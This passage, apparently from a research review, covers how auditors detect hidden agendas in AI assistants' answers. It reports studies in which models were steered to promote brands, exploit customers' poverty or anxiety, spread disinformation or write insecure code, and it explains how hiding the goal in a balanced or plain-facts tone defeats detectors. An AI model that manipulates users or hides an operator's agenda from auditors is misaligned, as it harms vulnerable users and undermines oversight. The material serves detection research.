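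About a third of the answers contained one, too. Precision would be lower in ordinary use if advertisements were rarer.

### When advertisers bid on words

Future advertising systems may not insert anything. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* describes two kinds of proposals for selling space in AI answers, which differ in what advertisers bid for.

In a segment auction designed by Hajiaghayi and colleagues, advertisers compete for each segment of the answer, such as a paragraph. The system weighs each bid, the advertisement's relevance to the query and the chance that the user will click on it, then gives the chosen advertisement to the model that writes the segment. In a related design by Dubey and colleagues, advertisers bid for prominence, and a higher bid can buy more words or a better position. The advertisement remains a recognisable unit in both designs, so a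 detector trained on the Webis data has a distinct target.

In a token auction, advertisers bid to change the probabilities from which the model picks each word. Dütting and colleagues propose giving each advertiser its own language model, which supplies the probabilities that advertiser would prefer for the next word. The system then combines the probabilities from all the models, giving more weight to higher bids.

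Suppose an assistant has written "I recommend the" and must choose a laptop. Left alone, it would choose the Aldern with a probability of 70% and the Corvo with 30%. The model working for the Corvo's maker prefers the Corvo with a probability of 90%, and its bid earns it a quarter of the weight. If the system takes a simple weighted average, the chance of a Corvo recommendation becomes

0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90% = 45%.

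Out of 100 students who ask, the assistant now recommends the Corvo to 45, up from 30. The bid is responsible for 15 of those recommendations, but the text doesn't show which 15, because the assistant could have written the same sentence without the bid. The bid can also influence every adjective and the choice of each next fact, so the whole answer may lean slightly towards the advertiser without containing an advertisement that anyone could cut out.

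The researchers expected token classifiers to detect this kind of advertising better than sentence classifiers, because token classifiers don't need a self-contained passage, but they left testing this to future work. Training such a classifier would be difficult, since the correct label for "Corvo" depends on what the assistant would otherwise have written. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the bids would determine the label, but only the company running the auction has both sets.

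Soumalias and colleagues propose a similar system that limits how far the final probabilities may move from those of a reference model built to satisfy users. A tighter limit protects the student better but makes the remaining influence harder to detect.

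## Why do detectors fail when nobody tells them which agenda to look for?

Researchers trained the best advertisement detectors on thousands of labelled advertisements, but an auditor examining an unfamiliar assistant may not know whether its operator wants to sell laptops, win votes or keep people chatting. Judges that have to look for any agenda tend to miss a lot of steering or flag many clean answers. When steering is rare, even a modest rate of false alarms makes most flags wrong.

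### Ten kinds of hidden intention

Srivastav and colleagues drew up ten categories of hidden intention from research in psychology, communication and politics. For each category they set up a language model that steered its answers on one topic and answered normally on others. A second version steered the same way on a different topic, which let them check whether a detector had learned to recognise the steering or only the topic.

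| Category | What the model did | First topic | Second topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Avoided a clear answer | AI | Exercise |
| Authority bias | Claimed false credentials | Law | Science |
| Safetyism | Dodged harmless questions | Pizza | Plants |
| Simulated consensus | Invented widespread agreement | Intermittent fasting | Swimming |
| Unsafe coding | Wrote insecure code | Python | Java |
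| Commercial manipulation | Promoted one brand | Cars (Mercedes) | Laptops (Lenovo) |
| Political manipulation | Promoted extremist views | Immigration (right) | Equality (left) |
| Selective personalisation | Reinforced the user's beliefs | Electric cars | Remote work |
| Emotional manipulation | Made the user feel guilty | Food | Work |
| Disinformation | Spread falsehoods | China | Russia |

The test has about 400 prompts per category, or 4,000 in all, and roughly half received steered answers. Only some categories resemble the shop's laptop reply. A refusal to discuss pizza, for example, serves no obvious agenda, and a fact-checker could catch much of the disinformation.

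### Classifiers that learn the topic

The researchers first tried static classifiers, one for each category. These work much like the sentence-pair detectors for advertisements, but they take the question and the whole answer as input together.

These classifiers were very accurate on new answers like those they had trained on, but they often flagged normal answers that resembled the steered topic. For example, a classifier trained on evasive replies about pizza could flag a straightforward description of Detroit-style pizza. Adding normal answers from the second version to the training data fixed this problem, but accuracy then collapsed on steering in a new context, such as evasive replies about plants.

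The classifiers probably failed because all the steered answers in each category's training data were about the same topic. If every evasive reply is about pizza, a classifier may learn to detect pizza rather than evasion. In a few categories the classifiers did moderately well on the new topic, but only because the steered answers shared stock phrases, such as formulaic refusals. Systems entered in Touché's competition had a milder version of this problem with unfamiliar advertisements.

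*The Illusion of Intent* found a similar weakness in probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Probes for malicious requests had an AUROC of 100%, which fell below 10% when the researchers removed the most telling words. A score that far below 50% means the probes usually rated harmless requests as more malicious than the malicious ones.

### Judges with and without a category

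An LLM judge needs instructions instead of training examples. Srivastav and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. The first named the category to look for and described its signs. The second defined all ten categories, and the judge had to decide whether any was present. The third and vaguest gave only general hints about tone, framing and emotional appeals, and the judge had to decide whether the answer contained hidden intentions.

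| Judge | What the instructions gave | Steered answers missed | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The category | 12% | 10% |
| | All ten definitions | 9% | 29% |
| | No category | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | The category | 18% | 11% |
| | All ten definitions | 18% | 21% |
| | No category | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | The category | 22% | 10% |
| | All ten definitions | 33% | 13% |
| | No category | 52% | 3% |

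When a detector isn't told which category of agenda to look for, it applies its own threshold for how much influence is suspicious, and these thresholds vary widely between models. Without a category, o3 missed more than half of the steered answers but flagged very few clean ones. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% of the steered answers but flagged 66% of the clean ones. When it had the category, it missed 7% of the steered answers and flagged 15% of the clean ones.

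Giving GPT-5.4 all ten definitions did not make it more accurate overall. It classified about 80% of answers correctly with the definitions and 82% when given no category. With the definitions, it caught more steering but also flagged twice as many clean answers. Srivastav and colleagues rely on F1, a measure that gives no credit for passing clean answers, so they conclude that the definitions improve detection. A judge that flagged every answer in this test would score 67% on F1.

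Miss rates also differ widely between categories, which the averages don't show. When not told which category to look for, GPT-5.4 missed 99.5% of the strategically vague answers and o3 missed all of them. A hedged answer about exercise looks ordinary unless the detector has been told that hedging is the problem. Leaving out this category would reduce GPT-5.4's average miss rate from 27% to 19%.

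Naming the category often made judges less accurate on commercial manipulation, the category closest to the laptop reply. Six of the 11 judges were more accurate without the name. GPT-5.4 missed 51% of manipulative answers with the category named and 13.5% without it. It also flagged more clean answers without the name (26.5% compared with 17.5%), but its overall accuracy was still higher (80% compared with 66%). The category's definition mentions tricks such as decoy products and dynamic pricing, which may have led some judges to overlook plain favouritism.

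Srivastav and colleagues also read the reasoning traces of one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, meaning the text it wrote while working towards each verdict. QwQ often explained manipulative answers away as harmless. This is easy to do when the statements in an answer are true. For example, a judge reading the shop's reply could reason that weight is a sensible thing to mention because students carry their laptops to lectures. But this can explain only the steered answers that QwQ missed. When it wasn't given a category, QwQ missed 9% of the steered answers and flagged 50% of the clean ones, so most of its errors need another explanation.

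A judge can also detect a problem but have no suitable category for it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering assistant whose judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 114 cases the judge wrote a note about a mishandled basket or order confirmation, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. These were ordering errors, not manipulation, but an auditor whose list lacks the right agenda could lose information in the same way.

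### The arithmetic of rare steering

About half of the answers in this test contained steering. To find a judge's precision at other levels of prevalence, Srivastav and colleagues use the formula

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)),

where TPR is the true-positive rate, FPR is the false-positive rate and p is the prevalence. The top of the fraction is the share of all answers that the judge flags correctly, and the bottom is the share that it flags at all.

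When GPT-5.4 isn't told which category of agenda to look for, it has a true positive rate of 0.73 and a false positive rate of 0.10. The table shows what would happen if it checked 100,000 answers.

| Prevalence | Steered answers | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 36,500 | 13,500 | 5,000 | 88% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 730 | 270 | 9,900 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 73 | 27 | 9,990 | 0.7% |

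At a prevalence of 1%, someone checking the flags by hand would read about 15 answers for each steered one. At 0.1%, they would read about 138. The judge's error rates are the same in every row, but clean answers outnumber steered ones by more as prevalence falls.

Naming the agenda doesn't solve this. The same formula gives the precision of each judge at a prevalence of 1%.

| Judge | With the category | With all ten definitions | With no category |
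|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 4% | 7% |
| o3 | 7% | 5% | 14% |

o3 with no category has the highest precision, but it misses more than half of the steering. When steering is rare, precision depends mostly on how often a judge flags clean answers (its false-positive rate). If GPT-5.4 still caught 73% of the steering, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.7% for half of its flags to be correct when 1% of answers are steered, and about 0.07% when 0.1% are.

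This also changes the comparison between older and newer models. Srivastav and colleagues say that greater capability didn't help, because GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower F1 score than GPT-4.1 when neither was given a category. But GPT-5.4 flagged about half as many clean answers, which is the improvement that matters most. Its precision at 1% prevalence was 7%, which is still poor but higher than GPT-4.1's 4%.

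### How rare is steering?

Nobody knows how common hidden persuasion is in AI answers. The best figure for a related problem comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. The paper found that 0.076% of conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Most of this came from excessive agreement rather than a hidden agenda, but it makes a prevalence of around 0.1% plausible for some kinds of harmful influence.

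The system rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe, so it can have wrongly given that rating to at most about 0.076% of them. This is over 100 times lower than GPT-5.4's false-positive rate of 10%. A judge with a narrow definition and a high threshold can therefore keep false alarms very rare, though it may miss many real cases.

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe signs of the three main problems they studied in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. Hidden agendas are probably also more common in some topics than others, since an operator gains more from steering a purchase than a spelling correction. If an auditor chose topics where 8% of answers were steered, GPT-5.4's precision when it is given no agenda category would rise to about 39%.

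In principle, an auditor can estimate prevalence from the share of answers that a judge flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting this share for the judge's known error rates, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard formula, which is equivalent to

prevalence = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the 1% example, GPT-5.4 flags 10.63% of answers, and the formula correctly gives (10.63 − 10) / (73 − 10) = 1%. But if the auditor mismeasures the false-positive rate as 9% instead of 10%, the formula gives a prevalence of 2.5%. If the auditor measures it as 11%, the result is −0.6%, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such errors grow as the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates shrinks. The correction is therefore least reliable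 for weak judges, whose results need the most correction.

### Was the test too easy or too hard?

The steering in this test was overt, which made it easier to detect. The model with false credentials introduced itself as "a Senior Scientist with extensive experience" when explaining why oil and water don't mix. A careful operator would be subtler and could spread the influence over a long conversation instead of a single reply. Jiang and colleagues found that hiding the goal reduced the AUROC of their detectors from 92.6% to 86.3% on one task and from 88.9% to 80.5% on another. Miss rates could therefore be higher in real use than in this test.

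Other features of the test make the judges look worse than they are. Each answer was labeled for only one category, so a judge that wasn't told which category to look for could spot a different, real problem and still lose marks. Some of the code labeled "clean" may well have been insecure, too. GPT-5.4 flagged 55% of it when told to look for unsafe code. Three annotators checked a tenth of the data, and their majority verdict disagreed with one in eight of the unsafe-code labels they checked.

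Srivastav and colleagues accept that overlapping categories explain some of the false alarms, but point out that overlap can't explain the misses, because a judge that missed a steered answer had found no hidden intention of any kind in it. The 10% false-positive rate in the precision example may therefore be somewhat too high, and the 73% true-positive rate is probably too high for subtler steering.

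### Is the difficulty fundamental?

Srivastav and colleagues call detection fundamentally difficult, because steering is rare in ordinary use and nobody can list every agenda in advance. They infer that bans on manipulative AI, such as the European Union's, will be hard to enforce. The rarity argument is sound for any judge with a false-positive rate near 10%, but it doesn't show that the rate must stay that high. The evidence about more capable models is also thin, because it comes mainly from comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4, which is no longer among the strongest models.

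Newer judges still disagree. In *ASSERT* (2026), three of them looked for deception in the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 reported it in 80%, GPT-5.5 in 82% and Grok 4.3 in 95%, so Opus and Grok must have disagreed about at least 18 conversations. The rates don't show which was right. Changing how much evidence the GPT-5.5 judge needed to report deception moved its rate from about 80% to over 90%.

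*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its judge read arguments from an aligned and a misaligned model without knowing which was which, and consistently rated the misaligned one as more manipulative, for reasons such as omitting key facts. The laptop reply is slanted by the same kind of omission. But the experiment was small, detection rates varied between runs, and a higher rating for one model overall doesn't show that the judge can pick out individual steered answers.

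*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) challenges the claim most directly. Amram gave a small assistant model a secret desire to harm the user, but told it that the situation offered no opportunity to do so, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram filtered out any answer that looked harmful or unusual, leaving answers that looked like ordinary good advice.

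Instead of asking a judge for its opinion, Amram used a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The base model calculates how probable an answer would be after a description of a secretly harmful assistant, and how probable it would be after a neutral description. The score is

log P(answer | harmful description) − log P(answer | neutral description).

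A score of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as likely under the harmful description. One answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers.

Given 30 answers, this method distinguished the secretly harmful assistant from one without the secret instruction with an AUROC of 94%. As judges, GPT-4.1 scored only 48% and the model that had written the answers scored 36%, although Amram showed them both candidate instructions. Knowing the agenda didn't help these judges, because the evidence was in small shifts in word choice that they couldn't recognise. A base model from a different family also detected the shifts, with an AUROC of 82%.

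This is good evidence that text can contain a signal that a judge misses. It is weaker evidence that auditors can find an agenda nobody has thought of, because the method needs a list of candidates. Given 30 answers and six candidates, it identified the right agenda 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Amram tested only small models with instructions in the system prompt, so the method might not detect an agenda that a model acquired in training.

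Amram also tried a generic description of an assistant with "a hidden intention". It distinguished the secretly harmful assistant from the one without the instruction just as well, with an AUROC of 95%. It scored even higher, 100%, on an assistant whose only special instruction was to love owls and show it. The generic description was mostly detecting that the assistant had a special system prompt, and most commercial assistants have one, including harmless ones.

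## Can an outsider tell a hidden goal from ordinary advice?

Outsiders such as a company that hosts other firms' chatbots, a browser extension, or a consumer-protection agency investigating a complaint may be able to read a chatbot's conversations, but they usually can't see its system prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested how much such outsiders could work out from the customer's message and the reply alone. Their detectors were fairly good at telling that a reply exploited the customer, but much worse at telling whether an operator had given the assistant a goal when the assistant hid it.

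### How the researchers built the test

The test uses 540 everyday decisions between two options, 45 in each of 12 areas such as health, housing and travel. The researchers first recorded which option each model clearly preferred without a goal, then made the other option the operator's goal, as with the airline's $420 refund and $150 voucher. If a model recommends that option more often once it has the goal, the operator's instruction is probably the cause.

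They then wrote pairs of customer messages that differ in one sentence, which says either that money is extremely tight or that it is not an issue. For each message, they collected two replies with no goal and two under each of four versions of the goal.

Three more pairs of messages cover anxiety, a lack of knowledge and having nobody to ask for advice. The goal has four versions. One is stated openly, one is presented as approved company policy, one offers points for success (modelled on the hidden-objective advisers of Sabour and colleagues), and the assistant must hide the fourth. Across 15 models, 7,745 combinations of model and decision had a clear favourite. Each combination produced 80 replies, for a total of 619,600.

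Two LLM judges then labelled whether each reply pushed the goal option and whether it exploited the customer's disclosure to do so.

The matched messages show whether the pressure is aimed at vulnerable customers:

targeting = (rise in exploitation for the vulnerable customer) − (rise for the matched customer).

When the goal was openly stated, the open-source models' rate of exploitation rose by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. The models did not target people who had nobody to ask, and they exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than those who had it. Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money trouble. GPT-5.4 mini instead exploited customers who were short of money less than those who weren't. For example, when its goal was to sell a $120 seat selection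 to a customer with very little money, it advised the customer not to pay.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, encouraged 23 models to favour certain airlines. The models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight to disadvantaged users 49% of the time and to privileged users 64% of the time. This seems to be the opposite result, but Wu and colleagues counted recommendations, while the targeting measure counts arguments that use the customer's situation. An assistant can promote products to poor customers less often and still use their poverty as a selling point when it does.

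### Three questions about one reply

An agency that receives the reply recommending the voucher "considering how tight things are right now" could ask three questions about it. The researchers trained a detector for each.

| Task | Question | Replies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Does the reply push an option by exploiting what the customer disclosed? | All |
| Exploitation | Does the push exploit the customer, or is it ordinary sales talk? | Only those that push |
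| Attribution | Did the assistant have an operator's goal, or did it push the option without one? | Only those that push |

Models sometimes recommend the worse option without being told to, so an agency that blamed the airline for every bad recommendation would sometimes punish it for the model's mistake.

The detectors are small language models trained on replies from the nine open-source models with an openly stated goal. An auditor could produce such training data without anyone's cooperation. The researchers tested the detectors on new decisions, on the other versions of the goal, and on six closed models whose replies were not in the training data. Half of the test replies were positive cases, so precision would be lower where positive cases are rarer.

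Screening was the easiest task. Detectors that used both the message and the reply reached an AUROC of 94–97%. On exploitation, the best detector classified 79% of replies correctly from the reply alone. LLM judges with no training examples averaged 62% at most, even though the strongest judge was tested only on openly stated goals.

The judges may have done poorly partly because of how the researchers questioned them. They gave a single verdict on the whole reply, while the judges that labelled the data scored every sentence separately. Examples might also have helped. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) tested GPT-4 on a related task, sorting conversations by whether the chatbot recommended a product on request, without a request or not at all. GPT-4's accuracy was 65% with only definitions and 86% with one example of each type. That task is easier,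 since the transcript shows whether the user asked.

The detectors' scores depend on labels that also come from LLM judges. Two people labelled 300 of the replies, and where they agreed, the judges' verdict on exploitation matched theirs 96% of the time. But the detection tests leave out every reply on which the two LLM judges disagreed, and those are probably the hardest to classify.

### What happens when the assistant hides its goal

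The table gives the AUROC for exploitation and attribution. The detectors had trained only on openly stated goals.

| Models tested | Version of the goal | Exploitation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source | Openly stated | 88.6% | 94.9% |
| | Company policy | 88.1% | 95.9% |
| | Points for success | 89.0% | 98.4% |
| | Hidden, balanced tone | 89.4% | 61.2% |
| | Hidden, friendly tone | 86.5% | 88.3% |
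| | Hidden, plain facts | 90.6% | 48.0% |
| Closed | Openly stated | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| | Company policy | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| | Points for success | 91.3% | 94.8% |
| | Hidden, balanced tone | 90.1% | 53.3% |

Exploitation was as easy to detect with a hidden goal as with an open one. Attribution accuracy fell from about 95% to between 53% and 61% when the assistant wrote in a balanced tone, and to 48%, no better than guessing, when it gave only plain facts. A friendly tone hid the goal much less well, perhaps because warm encouragement is more like an open sales pitch.

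The lower score for hidden goals mentioned earlier (80.5% on exploitation) came from detectors trained only on hidden-goal replies, with far fewer examples. With equal numbers of examples, hidden goals were no harder (66.1% compared with 61.1%), although screening was still about 4 points harder.

One of the hidden-goal replies shows why recognising exploitation is different from detecting a hidden goal. A customer short of money asks a clinic's assistant about laser treatment, and the operator's goal is to sell a $3,000 package. Gemini 3.6 Flash sympathises about the budget, offers "an honest breakdown" of the costs, and ends by mentioning monthly payments that would let the customer "lock in the lower package rate today". The exploitation is visible in the text, because the reply turns the customer's lack of money into a reason to commit to $3,000. But an assistant with no sales goal could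 also have mentioned the payment plan, thinking it would help.

The assistants pushed a goal less when they had to hide it. The open-source models pushed a hidden goal in 26.2% of replies and an open one in 54.1%. When they gave plain facts, they pushed the hidden goal in only 21.4%. With no goal, they pushed the same options in 13.9% of replies, so the hidden goal added about 12 points and the open one about 40. Salvi and colleagues' bookselling assistant showed a similar drop when it concealed its goal. The drop was smaller for some closed models, and Gemini 3 Flash still pushed a hidden goal in 58.2% of replies.

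Concealment also changed which customers the models targeted. When the goal was hidden, the open-source models stopped targeting anxious customers but targeted those short of money about as much as before. The closed models targeted customers short of money more than before, by 14.9 points compared with 9.0. A calm comparison of costs leaves little room for emotional pressure, but an argument about money fits easily into it.

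### Could people tell?

The two human annotators also tried attribution, on 50 pushes from the open-goal test and 50 from the hidden-goal test.

| | Open goal | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 64% | 56% |
| Annotator B | 80% | 66% |
| Detector, reply only | 88% | 58% |
| Detector, message and reply | 92% | 56% |

With 50 replies, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so annotator A could have scored 56% by guessing. Annotator B probably did a little better than guessing. Both had already studied hundreds of such replies, so an ordinary customer would be unlikely to do better than they did.

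LLM judges did worse than guessing on hidden goals. GPT-5.4 mini had an AUROC of 77.8% on open goals and 44.3% on hidden ones, and Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 70.5% to 46.5%. Both tended to rate pushes with a hidden goal as slightly less suspicious than pushes with no goal, possibly because an assistant sounds more neutral when it is trying to.

### What the customer's message adds

The best detector's accuracy on exploitation rose from 79% to 83% when it read the customer's message as well as the reply. The reply alone contains much of the evidence, because an assistant that exploits a customer's remark usually repeats it.

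The customer's message matters far more when the wording of the reply is ambiguous. For example, an offer to be the adviser you can always turn to puts pressure on a customer who has nobody to ask, but hardly any on one with a helpful family. To test this, the researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and had the judges label the same reply again. On replies whose label changed, a detector given only the reply was right exactly half the time, because each reply appeared once with each label. A detector given only the message was right 59% of the time, and one given both was right 96% of the time. Many of the altered conversations read oddly, but accuracy with both was still 94% on those the judges considered natural.

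The customer's message made almost no difference to attribution, changing the AUROC by at most 0.6 points. This is expected, because the customer writes the same message whether or not the operator has a goal.

### New customers and new ways of hiding

Detectors for exploitation lost little performance under most changes. Leaving a whole subject area out of the training data lowered AUROC by 0.2 points, and leaving out a family of models lowered it by 1.4. Rewriting the replies to remove telltale phrases such as "given your" lowered it by 3.2, so the detectors weren't relying only on stock wording.

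Detectors had more trouble with an unfamiliar kind of vulnerability. When the researchers trained a detector on three of the four disclosed situations and tested it on the fourth, its AUROC was 73%, compared with 84% for a detector trained on the same number of examples from all four. This is likely because assistants use different arguments on different people. They mostly offered anxious customers relief, and told those short of money that the cost was really a saving or an investment. With people who had nobody to ask, their most common tactic was to offer themselves as someone to rely on. A detector trained to spot false savings may not recognise false friendship. The test did not include grief, illness or addiction, and an operator could find customers with any of them.

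Even for familiar vulnerabilities, the detectors missed exploitation most often when the customer was vulnerable. In the open-source models' replies, the best detector missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes to customers short of money, compared with 10.4% for customers who said money was no problem. Sympathetic and exploitative replies both mention the customer's worry, so they share much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues suggest using a lower threshold to flag replies to vulnerable customers, or having a person check them.

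Better training data greatly improved attribution. Training a detector on all four versions of the goal, including the hidden one, raised its AUROC on the closed models' hidden goals from 53.3% to 84.3%, and lowered it by less than 2 points on the other versions. Training on a mixture without hidden goals was not enough, as that detector scored 59.5% on the open-source models.

An auditor can't know in advance how an operator will hide its goal, but training a detector on other hiding styles helps. A detector trained on open goals and two hidden styles scored 81.7% on the balanced tone and 79.8% on plain facts, with the tested style left out of training each time. Both scores are large improvements on 48%, though detectors trained on the plain-facts style itself reached 99.6%.

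### Does the detector recognise the goal or the tone?

The 99.6% score on plain-facts replies is suspiciously high, because that style had been impossible to attribute. The comparison replies came from an assistant that had neither a goal nor an instruction to stick to plain facts. A detector could therefore score very well by learning that unusually dry replies come from the assistant with a goal. It might then flag an honest company's assistant just because the company prefers brief, factual replies.

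There is some evidence that the detectors did not learn to recognise goals in general. If they had, they should also work when the goal is openly stated, but a detector trained on the factual style had an AUROC of 45.9% on open goals, and one trained on the balanced style had 57.9%. However, the detector trained on the balanced style scored 94.2% on the friendly style and 92.8% on the factual one, which don't sound alike, so hidden goals may leave some common trace. A fairer test would include assistants that are instructed to sound balanced or factual but have nothing to sell. Amram's generic description of a hidden intention had a similar weakness.

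The label also shows only that the operator had a goal, not that the goal changed this particular reply. The rate of pushes was 26.2% with a hidden goal and 13.9% without one, so about half of the pushes made with a hidden goal might have happened anyway.

### The same words from an honest adviser

A detector can fail because it has learned the wrong cues, which better training can fix, or because the text doesn't contain the answer. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains the second limit for a different problem, telling human essays from AI ones, but the mathematics applies to any two sources of text. If both sources are equally common, the lowest average error that any detector can achieve is

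½ × (1 − D),

where D is the total variation distance between the sources. It is 0 if they produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

Suppose an honest assistant and a steered one both recommend the Corvo, each using one of the same two replies, one that mentions the memory and one that omits it. The honest assistant omits it 40% of the time, to be brief, and the steered one omits it 80% of the time. D is then 0.4, and the lowest possible error is 30%. The best rule is to flag every reply that omits the memory. This wrongly flags 40% of the honest replies and misses 20% of the steered ones. No detector can do better, because the replies it gets wrong are word for word the same as replies it gets right.

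The same distance sets a ceiling on the AUROC. By a formula in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), the best possible detector scores

½ + D − D²/2.

Detectors trained on hidden goals in a balanced tone reached 95.5% on the open-source models, which means D was at least 0.7. The replies with and without a goal were therefore quite different, and the detector that scored 61.2% on them failed because it lacked the right training. But this D applies only to this experiment, where the two sets of replies may also have differed in tone. It could have been much smaller if the honest assistants had written in the same balanced tone.

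In the extreme case, a shop wants to sell the Aldern, which the assistant would have recommended anyway. The replies are identical with or without the shop's goal, so D is 0 and no amount of training or extra text would help an outsider detect it. Jiang and colleagues always set the goal against the model's own preference, so their results don't cover operators whose goal matches that preference.

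Plain, factual steering is the hardest kind to tell from ordinary advice because it uses only what an honest adviser would also use. Good advice rarely contains false claims or threats, so these are evidence of something wrong, while a true statement about battery life is not. The operator influences which true statements appear, but honest advisers also have to choose which ones to include. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, point out that a model's ordinary biases also work through emphasis and omission. Even advice to "check reviews before buying" could be neutral help or a paid promotion for a review site.

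Ordinary AI advice is full of persuasion, so finding persuasion in an answer isn't enough to reveal a hidden goal. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models that had no instruction to persuade. An LLM annotator found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human answers to the same questions on Reddit. The definition of persuasion was broad, and the most common technique was an appeal to logic. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, framing became more common and encouragement to reflect almost disappeared. An outsider might notice this shift over many replies, but it is normal for a single reply to frame its advice and not invite reflection.

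Manipulative text is stronger evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what the operator asked for. In *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), seven annotators judged conversations written by three models that are now old. They found manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the prompt asked for it, 75% of those where it asked only for persuasion, and 10% of those where it asked the chatbot to be helpful. So if a company's assistant frightens customers into buying, the company may only have told it to be persuasive.

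Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that the assistant recommends a product with the commercial instruction in place, minus the probability that it does so without the instruction. Jiang and colleagues could measure both probabilities for the airline's voucher because they wrote the system prompt and could remove it. An outsider with one conversation has only a single reply from one of the two conditions, so they can't calculate the difference. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose treating attribution as a separate step, and suggest that platforms could make operators register their commercial goals.

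An agency doesn't always need to know where a reply came from. If an assistant uses a customer's poverty to sell them a voucher worth $270 less than the refund, the airline should fix it, whether the cause is an instruction or the model. The laptop reply is harder to deal with because it doesn't pressure the student. A detector for exploitation would probably pass it as ordinary sales talk, and the remaining objection is that it left out the memory.

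## How can slant be measured when every statement is true?

To measure slant in accurate text, an auditor has to compare the text with something outside it, such as other coverage of the subject, a list of relevant facts, or a reader's sense of what a fair answer would include. These comparisons don't always give the same result.

### Five kinds of slant

Suppose a city raises its minimum wage. Within a year, the hourly earnings of low-paid workers rise by 20%, and 12% of small businesses move to neighbouring areas where wages are lower. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this invented case and 449 others like it, each with evidence for both sides. If we add to this case that employers also cut low-paid workers' hours by 15%, weekly pay rises by only 2%.

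An answer can slant this story in at least five ways without a false statement.

| Kind of slant | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choosing mostly facts that favour one side | "Hourly pay is up by 20%, and 88% of small businesses have stayed." |
| Omission | Leaving out a fact that would change the reader's conclusion | "Hourly pay is up by 20%" (with nothing about shorter hours) |
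| Emphasis | Giving one fact more space or force | "Hourly pay is up by a full fifth, an extra $3 for someone who earned $15, though some businesses left." |
| Order | Putting a fact where it has more influence | "Some businesses left, but hourly pay is up by 20%." |
| Framing | Describing a fact in words that favour one side | "88% of small businesses stayed" instead of "12% left" |

Selection and omission overlap, since choosing some facts means leaving out others. But selection concerns the whole mix of facts, while a single omission can mislead even in an answer that gives each side equal space.

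Framing is the easiest of the five to study one sentence at a time. In *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) used 26,464 sentences to define 38 types of bias in six families. They annotated a random sample of 155 biased sentences and found that framing was the most common family, and word choice was the most common type of framing. These frequencies may partly reflect how they found the sentences, because their bias-detection tool had flagged more than half of the collection.

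Menzner and Leidner require each type of slant to be recognisable from a sentence or short passage alone, so they exclude the placement of information within an article and the neglect of a topic across many articles. Like other methods that score single sentences, theirs can't flag an omitted fact.

### Why omission needs a reference

The sentence "hourly pay is up by 20%" reads the same whether or not working hours fell. A detector needs information about the hours from another source, and a way to judge whether they matter.

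Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) tested the second step on its own in *Beware of deception*. They define a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally leaves out details that would significantly change its meaning. One example is a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census, which omits that the government would supply them.

In one experiment, a small language model learned to sort political claims into true, half-true and false, using explanations by the fact-checking site PolitiFact as evidence. Its F1, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, was 72% when it read a whole explanation (about six sentences on average) and 82% when it read only the one or two most relevant sentences. Less relevant sentences can therefore dilute the evidence as well as the answer.

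Going by the test set's totals, the better version recognised 408 of 481 half-truths but also labelled 96 of 460 true claims as half-true. It also relied on PolitiFact's staff having already worked out what each claim left out. An auditor of AI answers would have to do that work.

### Comparing coverage of one event

Several news outlets usually cover the same event, so each article can be compared with the others. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) uses this comparison to find important statements that an article leaves out.

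1. They grouped articles from 41 outlets by event and chose 82 controversial events, such as the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.
2. They split the articles into sentences and grouped the sentences that said nearly the same thing.
3. Ten people from a university lab read a neutral report of each event and rated how important each group of sentences was to the story.
4. The researchers trained language models to predict these ratings from a sentence and part of another article about the event. They had 3,346 examples.
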